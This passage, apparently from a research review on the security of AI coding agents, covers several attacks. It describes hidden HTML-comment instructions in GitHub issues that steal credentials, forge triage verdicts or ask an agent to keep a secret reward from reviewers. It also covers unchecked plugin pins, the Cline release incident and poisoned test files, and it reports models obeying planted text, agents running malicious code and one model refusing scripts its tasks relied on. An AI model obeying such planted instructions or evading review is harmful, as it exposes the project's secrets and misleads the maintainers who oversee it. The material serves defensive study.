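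Utevsky also argues that Anthropic treats similar dangers inconsistently. If a project tries to switch off permission checks, Claude Code shows a separate red warning, and the default answer is to exit. A project that approves its own MCP server gets no such warning, although the server can act without waiting for the model. Anthropic replied that the two settings affect different surfaces and that the warning is an additional layer of defence on one of them. This explains the engineering difference but doesn't answer the complaint about consent, because a user who sees a warning for one danger may reasonably expect one for the other.

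Anthropic's position makes sense for a programmer working on her own project or her employer's, because she knows who wrote the settings and repeated questions about them would waste her time. It works badly for a programmer checking whether a stranger's library is safe. She has to say whether she trusts the project when she is starting the agent to find out. The old option to trust the folder without its MCP servers would have suited her fairly well.

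Adversa AI recommends that Claude Code bring back an explicit warning with refusal as the default, and ask for consent to each new MCP server. It also wants Claude Code to ignore server approvals that come from inside the project, so that a team wanting shared servers would opt in through settings stored elsewhere. This last change looks the most useful, because it would still work when the user isn't paying attention. Adversa AI estimates that developers can click through a trust prompt dozens of times a week, and they might soon do the same with a second prompt. Users can already set the same restriction themselves, in a settings file outside the project that overrides anything in the repository.

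The consent argument is weakest in a CI workflow. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* notes that Claude Code runs there without a terminal, so nobody sees a prompt. Adversa AI tested this on a repository they owned, and a planted secret reached their collection server seconds after the job started. An outsider would usually have fewer secrets to take because of GitHub's limits on forks. The project's owners could not have known what a later contributor would submit, even if installing the workflow counts as consent.

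### A pinned plugin that could change

A user who inspects code before trusting it needs some assurance that the same code will run later. For plugins, which are packages of extra tools and instructions that users install into an agent, the usual method is pinning. Git gives each saved version of a project a fingerprint, and a plugin marketplace can record the fingerprint of the reviewed version. The agent should then install only that version, even if the author later publishes a new one.

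AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned version of a plugin but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return different code while the pin still appeared to be in force. That code ran with the user's permissions, and if automatic updates were on, the user did not have to click anything.

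The attacker needed control of the repository behind a plugin that the victim had already installed, which is harder than submitting a pull request. AIR Security's earlier research suggests that attackers can get this control. The company counts 925 skills, a related kind of add-on, that were hijacked through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. AIR Security has a commercial interest because it sells a plugin marketplace, which it says the flaw did not affect, but its technical point is sound. The agent fetches the code, so the agent has to check the result, and careful review by a marketplace can't fully make up for a missing check.

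Consent offers little protection here, because the user agreed to one version and received another. Anthropic and OpenAI both fixed the flaw. Sakis's *Plugin4Shell* (2026) and Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (6 October 2026) both list Claude Code 2.1.179 and Codex 0.146.0 as the first safe versions. As of 21 September, Copilot had no fix, and Gemini CLI was not going to get one because Google had discontinued it.

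Judging by the version numbers, Anthropic had fixed the plugin flaw by June, well before AIR Security published it. The Claude Code release of 25 June, in which Manifold found the startup flaw, would have included the plugin fix. Copilot users without a patch could presumably lower their risk by turning off automatic plugin updates, but they would then have to install security fixes by hand.

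## Instructions hidden in GitHub issues and pull requests

Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue on a public project, which takes much less effort than hijacking a plugin or getting a programmer to unpack an archive. Many projects now have an agent read every new issue. Most of the attacks described so far came from researchers testing what was possible, so they are poor evidence of how often attackers try this. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to AI agents. They found 2,281 examples, 43 of which were attacks on someone else's agent.

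### Two versions of one page

People write on GitHub in Markdown, a simple formatting notation that GitHub converts into the page visitors see. Markdown can include HTML comments, which GitHub never displays on that page. Most are harmless, such as a reminder in a project's issue template to list the steps that cause the bug, which contributors see while filling it in. Most agents receive the original Markdown, so an agent can read text in an issue that a maintainer viewing the page can't see.

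Trojan Source also showed people different text from what machines read, but it relied on unusual characters that vendors could flag. HTML comments are an ordinary feature and don't stand out. In issues, pull requests and comments, Nakibly and Babo looked only for HTML comments. They searched READMEs for other hiding techniques too, and 105 of the 107 repositories where they found text aimed at agents used HTML comments. Invisible characters, which appear in many published demonstrations, carried an instruction to an agent in one README out of two million.

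The likely victim of an attack depends on who writes a page and whose agent reads it. Maintainers write a README and visitors' agents read it, so an attack there harms visitors and normally needs a maintainer willing to harm the project's own users. Anyone can write an issue, and the maintainers' agents read it. Those agents often hold the project's credentials, so an outsider who misleads one can act with the project's permissions, which makes the agent a confused deputy of the kind Hardy described.

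The same words can also be harmless or hostile depending on who wrote them. A project can configure its own agent to skip a security check, but an outsider who tells that agent to skip it is attacking the project. Nakibly and Babo therefore define an attack as text that tries to make another party's agent act against that party's interests. Under this definition, a project owner who plants text to test her own agent is not an attacker, but one who hides instructions for visitors' agents can be.

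The definition still leaves some hard cases. One README tells coding agents to carry out a long installation and training sequence without asking the user to confirm anything. Its author may only have wanted to save people time, but the researchers count it as an attack because it removes the user's chance to object. To separate attacks from security research, they left out 11 harmless probes plainly labelled as tests. They kept probes that sent data to services security researchers often use to confirm that an attack has worked, because such a service can receive real secrets.

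### How the census worked

Two thirds of the material came from a complete crawl of the 95 million public issues and pull requests created on GitHub between 1 June and 30 September 2026. The rest came from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, which extended the search back to August 2025 and added comments and reviews. By August 2026, GH Archive held only about 2% as many issues as the crawl, so the census missed most comments.

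Searching for suspicious phrases did not work. In a trial on one month of data, a list of 3,721 phrases produced 123 candidates after automatic filtering, and 116 of them were false alarms. Many came from people discussing prompt injection or testing tools that detect it. The researchers switched to looking for any hidden content and then working out who it was meant for.

| Step | Items left |
|---|---|
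| Issues, pull requests and comments searched | 142,716,078 |
| Contained hidden text, after removing routine markers left by software | 4,902,477 |
| Flagged by a fast screening model | 34,448 |
| Kept by a stronger model | 13,141 |
| Left after removing text copied from project templates | 5,251 |
| Confirmed by manual review as addressed to AI agents | 2,281 |

GitHub copies a project's template, including any hidden notes, into each new issue, so the notes appear to have been written by the person who opened the issue. Without the template check, 60% of what the stronger model kept would have been attributed to the wrong author.

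Manual review mattered even more for the attacks. The stronger model had labelled 1,019 of the items left at that stage as attacks, but only 32 were. The reviewers found the other 11 attacks among items with a milder label. A maintainer who relied on such a model for warnings would have to read about thirty false alarms for each real attack.

The reviewers could correct false alarms but could not recover anything that the screening model, GPT-5.6 Luna, had missed. Luna was the easiest of five models to mislead when the researchers later replayed the attacks. The researchers had told Luna to treat the hidden text strictly as data, but an attack that fooled it into answering "harmless" would not have been counted.

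The census also omits all visible text, commit messages, source code and instruction files. Its totals are minimums, and they don't measure how often people plant instructions in source-code comments.

### What people hide, and for whom

About 2% of the findings were attacks. The largest group, 1,519 findings or 67%, consisted of markers that projects used to coordinate their own agents. In one project, an agent about to start on an issue posts a hidden claim, waits a few seconds and rereads the thread. It leaves the issue alone if another agent's claim came first. Project insiders wrote 94% of these markers. An AI model read about two thirds of them, and a script read the rest and passed work to an agent. Five projects accounted for 56% of the markers.

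Another 374 findings (16%) were instructions that steer what an agent writes. About 40% of these set the language, tone or format for a team's AI reviewer, and the most common single request was for reviews in Japanese. About 11% were work plans written for an agent and deliberately hidden from human reviewers. These plans seem benign, but they get teams used to a person and an agent reviewing the same change from different documents. Another 6% were promotional, including one project's instruction that agents add its advertising header to files in other people's projects.

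The remaining 345 findings (15%) were restrictions on agents, mostly those that outside contributors use to prepare pull requests. In the complete crawl, 56% of these notes barred agents from filling in the part of the form reserved for a human, for example so that a person would vouch for the testing. About 32% contained requests for agents to identify themselves. Only 4% were traps meant to expose an agent by getting it to do something odd. Three organisations wrote 69% of the restrictions in the crawl, so the practice is not yet common.

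Of the 107 repositories whose READMEs contained text directed at AI, the text steered visitors' agents in 80, restricted them in 23 and attacked them in 4. Those 4 contained two distinct texts, each found in one repository and a renamed copy of it. A further search of 250,000 READMEs in newly created repositories found no attacks.

The coordination markers are also a risk because they are plain text in a public thread, so anyone who can comment can type one. Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers, across 10 projects, that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. If the agent or script that reads such a marker doesn't check who posted it, an outsider could approve their own change. The researchers saw no attack that copied a marker a project really used, but they didn't examine the projects' code for that check, so nobody knows how many of the 10 are exposed. They recommend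 accepting markers only from trusted accounts and, for anything that grants permission, using something visible that only maintainers can set, such as a label.

### The 43 attacks

Thirty-nine of the attacks were in issues and four in pull requests. Most came after an ordinary-looking report, such as a short bug description, so a maintainer who opened the page would have seen nothing strange.

The most common aim, in 19 cases, was to steal credentials from the agent's environment. Eight attacks tried to forge the agent's verdict. One told a project's triage agent, which labels and sorts new issues, that the issue had already passed its checks. The agent screened untrusted submissions, so a forged verdict would have let the attacker's issue through.

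The other 16 attacks were attempts to make an agent act for the attacker. The oddest targeted a small Discord game in which a bot filed players' feature requests as issues for the owner's coding agent to build. One player hid an instruction in a request, telling the agent to award that player a huge number of points and keep the reward secret during review. The player didn't need a GitHub account, but the attack depended on the agent treating a user's request as a specification.

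Eleven of those 16 came from one account, which posted the same issue in eleven of its own repositories on a single day, telling any agent that worked on the problem to promote the account first. These posts are the main reason only 24 of the 43 attacks (56%) targeted a specific agent the project ran. Without them, the figure is 24 of 32 (75%).

Nineteen attacks targeted projects run by Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine named the target agent's own tools or output fields, so the attackers had read the project's workflow files first. The accounts were not throwaways, since the median account was 2.8 years old when it posted, among the 35 attacks where the attacker's account still existed. Some of the attackers were probably security researchers, since six attacks used the data-collection services mentioned earlier and several targets pay rewards for reported flaws.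 Excluding those six and the promotional posts leaves 26 attacks.

By any of these counts, attacks on agents are rare, at about one in 3.3 million items. A single campaign against an older target produced nearly twice as many posts as all the attacks on agents that the census found in a year of data. It targeted workflow scripts that paste an issue's text straight into a shell, with no AI involved, and the census excludes attacks of this type. Owen (2026), in *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means*, summarises a report in The Register that the security company Radware, where Nakibly and Babo work, had found at least 83 of these posts to 61 repositories, with commands hidden in HTML comments. Most of them appeared within 43 minutes on 1 September.

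### Growth from June to September

Only the complete crawl can show a trend, because its coverage stayed constant.

| Month (2026) | New issues and pull requests | Coordinating own agents | Steering | Restricting | Attacks | Findings per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 18.9 million | 35 | 40 | 43 | 15 | 7.0 |
| July | 22.0 million | 84 | 72 | 41 | 5 | 9.2 |
| August | 24.8 million | 86 | 118 | 152 | 8 | 14.7 |
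| September | 29.4 million | 297 | 74 | 77 | 4 | 15.4 |

The overall rate more than doubled between June and September, almost entirely because findings from projects coordinating their own agents rose from 1.9 to 10.1 per million. The number of such projects grew from 11 to 69, so a single project doesn't explain the rise. The rate for all other findings was 5.2 per million in June and 5.3 in September, after a peak in August. Attacks did not increase. Without the eleven promotional posts, the monthly counts are 4, 5, 8 and 4, which are too small to show a trend in either direction.

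Attack text tends to stay online once posted. When the researchers rechecked on 10 November, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and intact, one had been edited and eight were gone. Seven of the eight had disappeared along with the promotional account's own repositories. Only one project attacked by an outsider had removed the text. Some maintainers had closed the issue, but any agent that later searches old issues for duplicates or background can still read a closed issue.

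### Replaying the attacks

The census counts attempts, and the researchers could not see whether any had worked. To estimate this, they gave each of the 43 items to five models. Each model received a short prompt assigning it the role of the kind of agent the attack targeted, along with four tools for running commands, reading files, adding labels and posting comments. The tools were mock-ups that recorded the model's requests without carrying them out. The researchers then repeated each run with the HTML comments removed.

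| Model | Obeyed the hidden text | Pointed it out | Gave no answer | Gave no answer with comments removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 24 | 16 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 0 | 22 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 of 43 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 43 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, obeyed eight attacks, one of them only in part. Four were attempts to steal secrets, and the other four were forged verdicts, half of all those in the census. Seven of the eight targeted triage agents, which is 41% of the census's 17 attacks on such agents. A project that pays for a model to read every new issue has good reason to choose a small, cheap one, so triage, the job most exposed to attack, may often go to the weakest model.

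The stronger models' resistance had drawbacks. Opus returned nothing in about half its runs, which blocked the attack but left the issue unsorted. In six runs it returned nothing even after the researchers had removed the hidden text. Terra nearly always ignored the planted instruction without mentioning it. A maintainer using Terra would be safe from these attacks but would seldom learn that one had arrived, and the hidden text would remain for the next agent to read.

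Four scores of zero offer limited reassurance because each model responded to each item only once, compared with five runs in *GitInject*. For attacks that needed several steps, Nakibly and Babo judged only the first step. Their prompts also only approximated those of the real projects, whose harnesses might or might not add protections.

No model obeyed an attack once the HTML comments were removed. This was expected, because a model can't follow an instruction it doesn't receive, and the researchers counted an action as obedience only if the same model did not take it when the comments were removed. The result does confirm that the filter removes what these attackers used. GitHub already applies such a filter to its Copilot cloud agent, which works on issues that maintainers assign to it. According to GitHub's documentation, the agent doesn't receive HTML comments from issues or pull-request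 comments, or any comments by people without write access to the project.

Removing every HTML comment would also break the coordination markers, reviewer settings and restrictions that make up 98% of the findings. Nakibly and Babo therefore suggest filtering by author, so that an agent receives hidden text only from the project's own members and bots. This seems a good rule for hidden text, but it can't cover everything outsiders write, because a triage agent has to read their reports. An attacker who expects the filter can write the instruction in plain view and hope the agent reads it before a person does. The researchers' other recommendation is more useful against that attacker. An agent that only labels issues doesn't need a shell or the project's secrets, and nothing important should depend on its verdict alone.

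### Comment and Control

Several research teams have shown that attackers can manipulate agents with visible text. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026), published in April 2026, describes attacks on agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Aonan Guan, a security researcher, found the first attack and worked on the others with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. In each case, an outsider's text led the agent to collect credentials from the machine it was running on and publish them on GitHub, where the attacker could read them without needing their own server.

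| Agent | Where the outsider's text was | What the agent exposed | Reward paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | Anthropic key and a GitHub token | $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action | Title of an issue and comments on it | Google AI key | $1,337 |
| GitHub Copilot agent | Hidden comment in an issue | Four credentials, including GitHub tokens | $500 |

The census would have missed the first two attacks because their instructions were in visible titles. Seeing the title doesn't help maintainers much when the agent starts as soon as someone opens the issue or pull request. The Copilot attack required a maintainer to assign the issue, but the part she could read looked harmless. GitHub had also given Copilot three safeguards that did not depend on the model, and Guan's attack bypassed all of them. GitHub now states in its documentation that hidden comments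 don't reach this agent. It may have added that filter after the attack, or the filter may not have covered the route Guan used.

The pull-request attack is harder to carry out than the table suggests because GitHub limits what pull requests from forks can do. Guan acknowledges this and says the attack works where owners have given jobs triggered by these pull requests access to secrets. The limits don't apply to issues, which don't involve forks.

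Anthropic rated the flaw critical, blocked one command and revised its documentation, but told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". GitHub closed the report as a known issue, then reopened it after Guan showed that Copilot's safeguards were meant to prevent this kind of attack. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reported that none of the companies had published a security advisory, so people running older versions might not have known to update.

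Similar findings followed through the summer. In June, Microsoft (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Code Action shielded a workflow's secrets from only some of the agent's tools. In July, Levi's *GitLost* (2026) showed that an issue in an organisation's public repository could make GitHub's own agent disclose data from the organisation's private repositories. In August, researchers at the Black Hat security conference demonstrated credential theft from agents running in the vendors' own repositories, according to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026). Smaller projects are unlikely to have configured these agents more safely than the companies that build them.

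### The unauthorised Cline release

One real incident may have begun with an issue. On 21 December 2025, the developers of the coding agent Cline set up a workflow in which Claude triaged new issues. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue, and that the agent could run shell commands. Its GitHub token had few permissions, which should have limited what a misled agent could do to the project. But the triage job shared a cache of build files with the nightly job that published new versions of Cline. Someone who controlled the triage job could tamper with files that the nightly job would load, and the nightly job held the credentials for publishing to Cline's users.

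In *Clinejection* (2026), security researcher Adnan Khan describes how he found the flaw and tested the first step in his own copy of the repository. He placed text in an issue title that presented the harmful step as routine preparation for the task. It worked every time, though he doesn't say how many times he tried. The workflow used Claude Opus 4.5, which had resisted attacks best in Dziemian and colleagues' competition. But that result averages over thousands of attempts of varying quality, and an attacker needs only one text that suits the target.

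Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried three more times to reach the company but failed. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within thirty minutes and began replacing its credentials, but someone deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes Cline's command-line tool. The next day, an anonymous person told Khan they had working Cline credentials. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied that it had revoked all the old tokens.

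On 17 February, somebody used the token that still worked to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only change was a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program that users had not asked for. The version stayed up for about eight hours, and the security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026). Cline compared the package with the previous one and found no malicious code. Its editor extensions, which have far more users, were unaffected because the company had replaced their tokens correctly.

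Nobody has shown that the intruder got in through the triage agent. Khan saw signs that someone had tampered with the nightly job's saved files between 31 January and 3 February, before he published anything. He calls the triage workflow the most obvious way in but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it. Cline's account describes how the attack could have worked but does not identify an issue that started it. The release came eight days after the agent was removed and also depended on an ordinary mistake with a token.

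Cline has since abandoned AI triage, stopped its publishing jobs from using saved build files and replaced its long-lived npm tokens. The company now describes giving a shell to a model that reads strangers' text as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". The triage agent's limited token had made the setup look much safer, because the token's listed permissions did not include the build files that the agent shared with the publishing job.

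## Building, testing and repairing poisoned code

An attacker can harm the user even if the agent ignores every planted instruction, because a coding agent also runs the code it works on. Unlike a malicious instruction, which the model must read and act on, malicious code works whenever something executes it, even if the model has never read it. In the startup attacks, the harness executed the code, but more often the agent executes it because the user has asked it to build or test the project.

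*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) treats attacks carried by code as a separate technique from attacks carried by text, but only four of its 169 test cases use code. Code is harder for the agent to follow once it is running. As *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out, only a script's output returns to the context, so the model can't see what else the script did.

### The CIPR benchmark

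Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how a user's ordinary choices affect this risk in *Beyond the Payload*. Their benchmark, CIPR (Coding In Poisoned Repos), uses 20 popular open-source repositories, five each in Python, JavaScript, C and Java. The researchers acted as an attacker who had got a change into the repository, for example through a pull request or a contributor's stolen account, but who knew nothing about what the user would ask for. The malicious code sent a system file to an outside server.

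The main experiment used Codex with GPT-5.4, which could run any command without asking. The researchers varied three things on the user's side:

- **The task.** The user asked Codex to install and run the project, to run its tests and make sure they passed, to fix a reported bug, or to add a requested feature.
- **The style of the prompt.** One style was plain. The others were chatty and vague, very short and indirect, or vague and full of typing errors. The researchers derived these three from 635 real prompts that people had posted on social media.
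- **The written guidance.** Codex had no extra guidance, a set of ordinary skills (reusable instructions for common jobs), or the same skills plus security rules. The rules included bans on executing unverified code and requirements to confirm before making network requests.

That makes 48 combinations. Zhu and colleagues ran each one on all 20 repositories with two versions of the malicious code, one less visible than the other, for 1,920 runs.

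The experiment measured two outcomes separately. An attack succeeded if a mock server inside the test container received the file. A run counted as a warning if Codex explicitly flagged the planted code, warned the user about it or refused to execute it, but not if it avoided the attack by luck. A model judged which runs counted as warnings. On a sample of 192 runs, it found 17 of the 20 warnings that human annotators had found and incorrectly labeled three other runs as warnings.

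### The same poisoned file under different requests

| Request | Attack succeeded (95% interval) | Codex warned the user |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% (41.1–50.0) | 9.4% |
| Prepare the environment | 24.9% (21.2–28.9) | 34.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% (11.9–18.2) | 1.5% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% (6.4–11.5) | 1.3% |

The attack succeeded about 5.3 times as often when the user asked for a test run as when the user asked for a bug fix. (The paper describes the spread as 4.5-fold, which doesn't match its own rates.)

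The malicious code was in a configuration file when Codex prepared the environment and in a test file for the other three tasks, so part of the difference between running tests and preparing the environment may come from the file rather than the request. The comparison between running tests and making repairs is more direct because both tasks used the same poisoned file.

Codex almost never gave a warning when it made repairs, so it was not more alert during those tasks. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent making repairs reads and edits more selectively, so it is less likely to execute the poisoned file. If so, a developer who asks for a bug fix and then has the agent run the whole test suite would probably lose most of that protection.

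A user might not notice a successful attack. In about half of the test runs that Codex completed successfully, the file had also reached the attacker's server. The completion figures are less reliable than the attack figures, because the paper gives a completion rate for Codex without skills or rules of 64.3% in one place and 36.8% in another.

### Test files as infrastructure

In the runs without skills or rules, Codex opened the poisoned test file less often than the poisoned configuration file (72.3% of runs against 86.4%). This does not explain why it missed the poisoned test file more often, because the gap was wider among the runs in which it had opened the file. In those runs, the attack succeeded in 51.3% of test runs and 26.4% of environment set-ups, and Codex gave a warning in 11.3% and 35.7%, respectively.

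Zhu and colleagues attribute this to why the agent reads each file. It treats the configuration as something to check when it prepares an environment, but when it runs tests, it treats the test files as infrastructure that has to work before the real task can proceed. They compare two matched runs on axios, a JavaScript networking library. While setting up the project, Codex noticed something suspicious in the configuration and warned the user before executing it. While running the tests, it read the poisoned set-up file, flagged nothing, and kept fixing errors and rerunning the tests.

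The request itself encourages this, because the user has asked for the tests to pass and a set-up file that fails looks like a problem to fix. A network connection may also attract less attention in test code, which does many things that would look odd in a configuration file, such as starting temporary servers. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the researchers never put the same code in both kinds of file under the same request.

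The agent didn't have to read the file at all for the attack to work. Day and colleagues' formula for planted text, reachability times compliance, therefore needs a second term for malicious code. If $r$ is the share of runs in which the agent reads the file, then

$$\text{ASR} = r \cdot s_{\text{read}} + (1 - r) \cdot s_{\text{unread}}$$

where the two values of $s$ are the success rates with and without reading. For planted instructions, $s_{\text{unread}}$ is zero. Zhu and colleagues' percentages imply that here it was about 27% for running tests (12 of 44 runs) and 50% for preparing the environment (11 of 22). The counts are small, but they show that the attack often worked on an agent that had never seen the code. They also imply that every warning in these two tasks came from a run in which Codex had read the file.

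Setting up an environment usually involves installing packages, which can also bring in code from outside the repository. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested agents on set-up documents that led to malicious packages. The agents corrected obvious misspellings of package names in nearly every run but were much worse at noticing that a package came from a bad source. An agent can see a misspelling in the text it reads, but it has to know who controls a source to judge it.

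### Security rules and late warnings

Adding security rules to the ordinary skills raised the share of runs with a warning from 10.1% to 14.8%. The attack success rate fell from 25.5% to 22.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The rate was 22.6% with no guidance at all. Zhu and colleagues say the warning often came during or after execution, when the file had already left the machine.

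A late warning still has some value, because the user can replace the stolen credentials. But it can't prevent the theft, and an agent that reads code, runs it and reports back within one turn may not tell the user anything until the turn ends.

Zhu and colleagues don't count how many warnings were late, so it is unclear how much of the result late warnings explain. The rules added warnings in fewer than 5% of runs. Even if every extra warning had arrived in time and stopped an attack, the success rate would have fallen by only about five percentage points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. The rules may have failed mainly because Codex still detected nothing in most runs.

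The overall rates also conceal differences between tasks. Averaged over the four prompt styles, the attack success rates were:

| Request | No skills or rules | Ordinary skills | Skills and security rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 44.7% | 48.8% | 43.1% |
| Prepare the environment | 29.6% | 26.3% | 18.8% |
| Add a feature | 11.9% | 16.9% | 15.6% |
| Fix a bug | 4.4% | 9.6% | 11.9% |

The rules seem to have helped when Codex prepared an environment, the task where it was already most likely to treat the poisoned file as something to check. They made little difference when it ran tests. When it fixed bugs, attacks succeeded more often with skills and rules than with neither, perhaps because the skills encouraged Codex to test its repairs more thoroughly. Each figure comes from about 160 runs, so these patterns are tentative.

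Zhu and colleagues recommend that the harness stop execution as soon as the agent raises an alert, and that a stronger check examine configuration and test files before anything runs them. Stopping execution would help only when the agent notices the danger in time. The stronger check would also cover files that the agent never opens.

### Written rules against text and against code

Day and colleagues' defensive instruction file more than halved the rate at which an agent obeyed a planted README. *EVOMAL* (2026) also reports that a written warning protected models against comments in retrieved code that were falsely labelled as mandatory. These results need not conflict with CIPR, because a rule against following planted text addresses a decision the model makes. After reading the README, the agent considers running the script, and it can decline and still explain the code as the user asked.

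*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex put instruction files in a user message, so a defensive instruction file also outranks a planted comment. That ranking has no effect on code that a test runner loads, because the code runs whether or not the model obeys it.

In CIPR, the rule against executing unverified code also conflicted with the task. Running a stranger's tests required Codex to execute the stranger's code, and checking all of it first would have been a much larger job than the user had requested. The requirement to confirm network requests was also hard to satisfy, because the agent was working unsupervised and the malicious code made the request itself.

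An agent's behavior is hard to predict when a written rule conflicts with its task. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four agents a rules file that required a safeguard against processing the same request twice, but also required them to do exactly what the task asked. Three agents left the safeguard out. Codex added it, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. Dhuri also tested whether the file kept agents from crossing security boundaries, but they tried to cross them only three times without the file and twice with it, too few to measure any effect.

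The two experiments on security rules also used different models, harnesses and wording, any of which might explain part of the gap. A better test would apply one rule to the same repositories with the same agent, once with a planted instruction and once with planted code.

### Two explanations for vague prompts

The style of the prompt affected the attack's success less than the task did. The attack succeeded in 25.8% of runs with the plain prompt, 26.5% with the one full of typing errors, 21.1% with the chatty one and 20.5% with the very short one. After adjusting for task and guidance, only the very short prompt differed significantly from the plain one, with the odds of a successful attack about 29% lower.

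Zhu and colleagues explain this in two incompatible ways. In the main results, they suggest that a short prompt makes the agent explore the project more thoroughly and so discover the poisoned file. In their case study, they say the agent does less. On one repository, Codex made 52 tool calls and ran six test commands after the plain prompt. After the short prompt, it made 37 calls and ran two test commands, stopping before it reached the malicious code.

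The data fit the second explanation better. More exploration should have led Codex to read the poisoned file and give warnings more often, but with the short prompt it did both slightly less often. It also completed fewer tasks, so any protection from shorter prompts would come mainly from Codex getting less work done.

Even the size of the effect is doubtful. The researchers ran a preliminary experiment on part of the same benchmark and chose the three styles whose results differed most from the plain prompt's, which tends to exaggerate differences. They recommend that harnesses rewrite users' requests into a standard, fully specified form. But more attacks succeeded with the plain prompt than with two of the three styles, so rewriting every request to resemble it might let slightly more attacks succeed.

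### Other agents and newer models

Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment without skills or rules on three other combinations of agent and model. The attack success rates were:

| Request | Codex, GPT-5.4 | Codex, GPT-5.5 | OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 44.7% | 41.9% | 13.1% | 12.2% |
| Prepare the environment | 29.6% | 23.8% | 12.2% | 7.6% |
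| Add a feature | 11.9% | 15.6% | 5.0% | 1.9% |
| Fix a bug | 4.4% | 10.6% | 0.6% | 4.6% |

Running tests had the highest rate in every column, although in OpenCode the rate was only slightly higher than for preparing the environment. Overall, GPT-5.4 was about three times as vulnerable in Codex as in OpenCode (22.6% against 7.7%), so the harness evidently matters considerably. OpenCode also completed fewer tasks, which may mean that it executed less code.

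Zhu and colleagues call Claude Code the most resistant, but they record it as completing none of its 610 tasks in this setting. Either it stopped early, which would have given the malicious code fewer chances to run, or the check for completed tasks didn't work with it. Its low attack rate is weak evidence of resistance until it is clear which happened.

Newer models resist planted text much better, but many still run malicious programs when the user tells them to. *APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on finance, law and consulting tasks in shared folders that an insider could alter. None of the attacks that relied on planted text succeeded against GPT-6 Astra, even though it read the text in 80% of the runs with static planted instructions. When the user told it to run a script that the attacker had supplied or replaced, the attack succeeded in 80% to 100% of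 cases. Across all twelve models, these script attacks succeeded in 73% to 84% of cases on average.

These were office workspaces, not code repositories, and the researchers ran each case only once per model. Still, the user's request was much like a request to run tests, because it gave the agent a legitimate reason to execute something an attacker controlled.

Claude Opus 5 resisted the same script attacks much better, and they succeeded only 3% to 27% of the time. Yang and colleagues found that attacks usually succeeded when an agent ran a script without inspecting its logic, and that Opus 5 examined some unfamiliar programs more extensively before running them. Opus 5 scored lower on the users' own tasks in the script attacks (0.70 to 0.73 out of 1) than in the attacks with planted text (0.80 to 0.85), probably in part because it refused to run scripts that the tasks relied on.

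## Who approves the agent's commands

In the CIPR experiment, Codex could run any command without asking. Most coding tools require some form of approval before running a command, and until recently the user usually gave it. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced an approval classifier that decides in the user's place, at first as a research preview. That August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans, and it is now the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Anthropic has published figures on both users and the classifier as approvers, so auto mode is a good case for comparing them.

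### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March, reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, puts the rate at 97%. Most prompts concern harmless commands that an attentive user would approve too, so these rates don't prove carelessness. Better evidence is how users avoid the prompts. By August, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

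This loss of attention under repeated requests is called approval fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or delivery pressure, so vendors shouldn't take it as evidence of what a user will want in future. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking more often can make an agent less safe, because every question uses up attention that the reviewer needs for later ones. That result comes from a model of reviewers, not a study of people.

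Some approval prompts don't give even an attentive user enough information to judge a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

### What auto mode checks

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

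- **Overeager behaviour.** The agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would allow, for example by using a credential it happened to find.
- **Honest mistakes.** The agent misjudges how far an action will reach, perhaps taking a shared resource for a test copy.
- **Prompt injection.** Planted text redirects the agent.
- **Misalignment.** The model pursues a goal of its own, which Anthropic said in March it did not currently see in practice.

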